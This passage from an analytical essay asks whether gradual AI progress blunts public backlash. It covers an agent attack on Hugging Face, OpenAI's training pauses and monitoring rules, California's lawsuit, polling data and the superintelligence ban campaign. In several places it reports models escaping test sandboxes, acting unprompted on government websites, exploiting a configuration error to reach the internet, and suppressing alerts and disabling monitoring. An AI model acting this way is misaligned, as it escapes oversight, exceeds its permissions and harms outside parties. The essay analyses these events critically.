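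The investigation mostly covered one week in July and left out earlier incidents, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. However, the researchers took no payment and said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI admitted in its own report, also published on 26 August, that it had missed chances to prevent the attack. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that staff saw models escaping from their closed test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. NASA similarly kept flying the space shuttle after it first found eroded O-rings.

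Mythos Preview had also escaped from its test environment before its announcement in April, and Goldstein gave that escape one sentence in a long article. People in the industry were therefore familiar with escapes before July. The attack on Hugging Face was shocking because it had a victim outside the company. As with Dresden, people reacted to a practice that had been going on for some time, and in this case they had a police report and a named company.

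### Two pauses and new rules

Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". By then OpenAI had already slowed some of its work. Immediately after the attack, it had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, one kind of training on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

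The company had never before paused development over safety, but the attack was only part of the reason. On 7 August, OpenAI had determined that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework already committed the company to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

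OpenAI began to change that rule as soon as it applied, just when it might have held the company back. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan on the day the company announced the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, which is a good reason to revise it.

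The new safeguards required more computing and could interrupt research, which is some evidence that OpenAI was serious about them. It separated its test systems more strictly from the internet and extended its automatic monitoring to far more of its research. When the monitors raised the most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

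A second pause soon followed. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In one case they had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Hours later the company announced that it had stopped training its latest models. President Trump rejected any wider slowdown. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

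OpenAI later said that this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and gave a different immediate cause. Its monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of all its most capable systems for 11 days, whereas in late May it had watched models escape and let the test continue. The shock had therefore made the company's standard stricter for at least two months.

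OpenAI then tried to write that standard down in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI's longer-term aspiration was for these to become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

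OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brought the new rules together. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company no longer gives models live internet access during training, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The most capable research models also stop if the control system itself fails.

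OpenAI wrote these rules and can rewrite them. The rules also depend heavily on monitoring, and in October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In November it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The rules may therefore protect less as models improve, even if OpenAI never loosens them.

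### California's lawsuit

Most of this reaction came from OpenAI itself. The main outside response was a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against the company on 16 November, 118 days after it admitted responsibility. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

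This delay does not fit a simple model in which every reaction fades after a jump. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and issued a subpoena on 30 September, so the state was becoming more active while OpenAI was returning to normal work. Investigators need time to collect evidence, and what they find can renew the shock. A New York Times article on 29 September could also renew it. The article reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. The executives told them testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible.

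California wants a court to issue binding orders to stop the alleged practices. Such orders could set a standard that OpenAI cannot change, which the companies' own policies do not. The state also wants the profits OpenAI made from the practices. The civil penalties may matter less. They are $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, so one violation for each of 80 incidents would total $400,000, though a court might count many more. The case had barely begun in early December.

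In the complaint, Bonta uses OpenAI's own promises as a fixed standard for judging its conduct. Part of the complaint rests on consumer law, which lets him compare what the company told the public about safety with what it did. Williams and colleagues had predicted that a court might hold an AI company to its written statements about risk in roughly this way. Bonta also argues that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

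OpenAI answered that its response to the attack had been extensive and transparent, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The second argument reduces the blame on OpenAI by spreading it across the industry, but it could strengthen opposition among people who already distrust AI. If no developer can reliably control its most capable models, that is a reason to object to building them at all.

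Hardly anyone drew that conclusion publicly. The chief executive of Hugging Face complained that OpenAI had neglected basic monitoring. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, wanted OpenAI's management replaced, in a post on the New York Times report (Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The state objects to developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implies that developing them with such safeguards might be acceptable. Like the Challenger inquiry, these critics discredited the people responsible and their methods, but not the activity itself.

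### How quickly the restrictions ended

The table measures each reaction by the restriction it produced.

| Restriction | Period in 2026 | Days | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public model of the Mythos class | 7 April to 9 June | 63 | Vetted access to the less restricted versions |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | 12 June to 1 July | 19 | No published standard |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Announced as complete on 18 August | 14 | Stricter isolation and wider monitoring |
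| OpenAI's second training pause | 20 September to 1 October | 11 | No live internet in training, reviews between stages |

Every restriction ended within about two months, roughly as the earlier arithmetic predicts for a jump when the baseline moves. The prediction is loose because the arithmetic does not specify how long a period lasts. If a period is the time between one model and the next, which was about two months for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the 63 days fit very well. But 30 or 90 days would not have seemed to refute the prediction.

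The restrictions also ended for reasons other than people getting used to AI. Anthropic had built new safeguards, the government had its own negotiations with the company, and OpenAI resumed training after closing a security gap. The figures measure how long companies and officials held back, and it would take polls to find out how long the public stayed alarmed.

People who think shocks can break normalization can point to the last column. OpenAI's rules were still in force in November, four months after the attack, and had become more detailed. They cost the company money and delayed its products. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. This would be unlikely if the industry had got used to runaway agents.

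The releases since then support the opposite reading. Fable 5.1 came out in September. On 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as Critical for hacking ability. In August, the possibility that a model had reached that level had helped halt training. Three months later, OpenAI was selling a model that it rated at that level, though it would say that it had put the necessary safeguards in place by then, and that may be true.

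The smaller incidents show the same drift. When OpenAI disclosed its agents' behaviour on government websites, Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was still the most severe event the company had seen. He was right, but the comparison made the later incidents look minor, even though agents acting without permission on a federal website might have been the year's biggest scandal if it had happened before July.

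The two readings describe different baselines. The shocks made companies stricter about how they contain and monitor models, and that change has outlasted the pauses. They did little to the level of capability that people accept, which kept rising with each release. A stigma against building superintelligence would have to affect that level, and so far only temporary measures have done so. The latest is Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models, which began on 30 November and had lasted less than a week by early December.

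In late November, OpenAI itself proposed limits on capability. It called for developers to agree on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, and to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate before going further. It wants the limits to change as confidence in safety improves and human capabilities grow, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This would replace a gradual rise with a series of stopping points, and crossing one without permission would be a recognisable violation. But the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it, so no company could yet be shown to have crossed it.

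## Public opinion about AI as capabilities rose

The restrictions that followed the shocks of 2026 lasted for weeks, but many Americans have been uneasy about AI for years. If gradual progress prevented a moral reaction, their concern should have stayed flat or fallen as they got used to each advance. A few pollsters have asked the same question often enough to test this.

### Questions that pollsters have repeated

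Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

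| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

The comparison with 2021 is not exact. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew asked that year about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained what they were.

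The share of all adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was making AI familiar to the public. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, while AI has gone from writing essays to breaking into other companies' computers. The earlier arithmetic predicts a level line like this when steps are steady and the baseline keeps moving. But if people had got used to chatbots, concern should have fallen after 2023, and it hasn't. The survey question also can't detect deepening worry, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

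Although overall concern has stayed level, it has also moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Since 2023, it has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, which is consistent with their getting used to AI, but risen by 13 points among adults under 30.

In another repeated survey, Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good. The share who said it does fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

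The recent rise in worry does not seem to come from the shocks of 2026, the announcement of Claude Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face. In March, before either, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that this was up 11 points from the previous April. By late September, after both shocks, the share was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

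Opinions about the pace of AI were similarly steady. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, 64% told a different pollster, AP-NORC, that it was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The pollsters offered different answer choices, so comparing their results could miss a small change, but there is no sign of a surge. The year's most dramatic events alarmed specialists without moving these figures, whereas worry about AI in daily life had grown during an earlier period without comparable shocks.

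### Wider use without greater comfort

At the same time, more people are using AI. NORC, the research organisation behind the AP-NORC polls, asked Americans how often they used AI in their everyday lives. Between April and November 2025, the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38% (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). By February 2026, about a quarter of adults were using chatbots every day, although half still did not use them at all (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). That November, Gallup reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily.

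Most adults under 30 use chatbots, yet their concern about AI has risen fastest, which suggests that contact with AI is not enough to make people comfortable with it. In Pew's survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. They may have good reason both to worry about AI and to use it, because a graduate who thinks AI will reduce the number of jobs still has to compete with applicants who use it.

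A similar pattern appears between countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". In Ipsos's 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Heavy use may not cause the fear, since rich countries also have more office jobs that AI could take over. These differences matter for any worldwide stigma because disapproval in the United States would affect most of the leading developers, while companies in more enthusiastic countries could carry on.

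### Worry, regulation and stigma

By late 2026 there was little doubt that Americans were worried about AI. Roser compared five random-sample surveys, and in each, more people were negative than positive about it. The size of the gap depended on the choices offered. Pew's question included a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's March question had no middle answer, and 55% expected more harm than good while 34% expected more good than harm.

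Polls like these measure several different attitudes.

| Pollster's question, 2026 | Answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life (McClain and Park) | 52% more concerned than excited | Worry |
| Future AI as a threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Worry |
| The pace of development (Labow) | 64% say too fast | Worry, and perhaps a wish to slow down |
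| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% in favour | Wish for regulation |
| Trust in leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 74% have little or none | Distrust of builders |

Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", but the question made it easy to express concern, and almost half of the 73% were only somewhat concerned. When asked what worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. There is some evidence that fear of extinction had been growing earlier, since YouGov found more Americans concerned about AI ending the human race than in March 2025.

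More people want AI regulated than want it stopped. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans agreed on this, and majorities of both (76% and 54%, respectively) thought development was too fast. But when Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred that they slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same preference for slowing over stopping. People who ask for safety standards usually consider an activity acceptable when done carefully, as they do aviation.

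None of these questions measures stigma directly. The closest is the one about trust in company leaders, in whom 45% of Americans have no trust at all, but a person can distrust an industry's leaders and still gladly take a job there. Newswav's *Anxiety around AI is growing rapidly in the US, research shows* cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year. To detect a stigma, pollsters would have to ask people whether they would be ashamed if their child joined an AI company, or would refuse to rent a flat to someone who worked at one.

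The polls are therefore strong evidence that gradual progress doesn't keep people calm. They don't show whether it prevents stigma, because widespread worry can last for years without turning into shared condemnation of anyone.

### How small changes can produce a sudden reaction

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how private attitudes turn into collective action. In the model, each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before joining. His main example is a riot, but the model also fits strikes, boycotts and public condemnation.

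In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

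If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, but a reporter would describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

The model also shows how accumulated change could produce a sudden reaction to AI. Suppose, again using invented figures, that thresholds are percentages of the population and form a bell curve, with about two-thirds of people within 12 points of the average. As AI advances, people become slightly readier to protest, and the average threshold falls. People stop joining when the share already protesting equals the share whose thresholds have been met.

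| Average threshold | 30 | 28 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who end up protesting | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 4.0% | Nearly 100% |

The last step is no larger than the one before it, and nobody's attitude has changed by more than a point. Before that step, an observer would have seen a fringe of protesters and might have concluded that everyone else accepted AI. This reaction only requires people to see enough others objecting. Unlike the cumulative threshold in the Iranian case, it does not require them to agree on how much change is too much.

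This makes a backlash hard to predict. Pollsters ask people what they think, but seldom ask how many others would have to speak out before they did (their threshold). Even knowing the average threshold exactly would not be enough. Granovetter showed that if the average stays at 25 but thresholds become slightly more varied, participation can jump from about 6% to nearly everyone. The result often depends on the few people with the lowest thresholds, and a poll of two thousand adults may include hardly any of them.

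The model does not show that a backlash is coming. If the average threshold were 60, a fall to 54 would change almost nothing. Real people also see only their friends and the news, not the whole crowd, so a protest can spread through one profession or city and stop. They also need something to join, such as the petitions and marches of the anti-nuclear movement, and someone who dislikes a new AI model may have no obvious way to show it.

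### Miller's case that a backlash could slow AI

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, predicted a moral backlash against AI in a 2023 essay. He observed that AGI forecasts usually focus on technical difficulty and assume that money and talent will keep flowing in. He thought a stigma could cut off both.

In Miller's account, professionals who lose their jobs to AI would be well placed to lead a backlash because they are educated and politically active, and would have time to organise, savings to live on and children whose prospects also look poor. Novels and films since *Frankenstein* have taught the public to fear artificial minds, so campaigners would only have to connect that fear to current events. Once a stigma took hold, Miller expected researchers to leave for well-paid software jobs without the stigma, and investors to avoid AI as some avoid tobacco and weapons. He thought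 AI researchers were especially vulnerable because they are used to admiration, unlike people who study intelligence or sex differences, who have had decades to adjust to hostility.

One reader replied that the benefits of AGI are so large that every company has a reason to keep going whatever others think. He compared AI to a nuclear weapon that produces gold until it gets too big. Another expected at least one government to treat AGI as essential to its security. Miller answered that the benefits of AGI are speculative, that behaviour genetics research also promised large benefits before it became disreputable, and that people who come to see an activity as evil stop believing in its benefits. His last point is plausible for a technology that most people have only heard about, but weaker for AI, because tens of millions of Americans now use it every day and can judge part of the benefit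 themselves.

The first reader also objected that "doing AI" is a much vaguer category than using human stem cells, since better software for understanding text is useful in almost every business. Embryo models, however, have shown that stem-cell research is less clearly defined than he supposed. A third reader accepted that outrage was likely but expected it to be misdirected, because misuse of today's AI would provoke it while the greatest danger lay in more powerful systems.

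The polls partly support both Miller and this last critic. Americans increasingly expect AI to take jobs (71% in Pew's 2026 survey, up from 64% in 2024), and they worry more about human misuse than about autonomous agents. A movement built on those fears might win protection for workers without restricting superintelligence.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that the work is safe and strong public support for it.

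More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed the open letter when it launched, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has since listed about 134,000 signatures.

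The signatories disagree about how much they are condemning. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore uses the language of stigma, calling the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the same text as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Under that reading, superintelligence would be acceptable once the measures existed.

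In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current course of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but he counted everyone who did not choose unregulated development as an opponent of the race. In the full survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a majority also expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway. People who think something is inevitable have less reason to protest against it, even if they disapprove.

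The institute's previous appeal, in March 2023, asked for a six-month halt to training, and Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). The 2025 statement has not stopped the companies either. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Nobody has shown that the statement led to the bill.

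In a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of likely voters supported the plan, but Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, wanted "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). That week President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and boasted that America was ahead, so he evidently did not expect the pursuit of superintelligence to embarrass him.

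The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. The ban is meant to cover systems before they become dangerous, but both abilities come in degrees, so companies could dispute whether a particular model has enough of either to be banned.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His support is a sign of moral unease inside the industry. But under the stigma Miller described, people like him would be leaving their companies, whereas these employees still worked there while criticising the pursuit of superintelligence.

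### Mathematicians object and adapt

Within a few months, mathematicians have seen AI produce major results in their own field. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions.

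On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026) that AI companies were harming the field by using famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. A company that races to collect proofs may get the solution without that understanding.

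The declaration came after a run of results, so small or frequent advances evidently do not prevent experts from objecting together. The medallists also blamed identifiable companies for a recognisable practice, which brings the declaration closer to stigma than most answers to opinion polls. But they did not condemn the use of AI in mathematics, and their complaint was not about building more capable systems or the risk of superintelligence.

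AI use continued to become more normal during the protest. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Without a comparable figure from before the declaration, nobody can tell whether the declaration slowed the spread of AI use. But the disclosures suggest that these authors were not ashamed of using AI, since people usually hide what they are ashamed of, although some journals may have required disclosure.

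The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in November that his own standard had changed quickly. He said an AI-assisted paper on quantum proofs would have been one of the top results of 2025, but he had almost forgotten it within days of its appearance.

Mathematicians are now arguing about credit. Thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The declaration's rule is easier to check than a limit on capability, because anyone can see whether a paper names an AI as an author.
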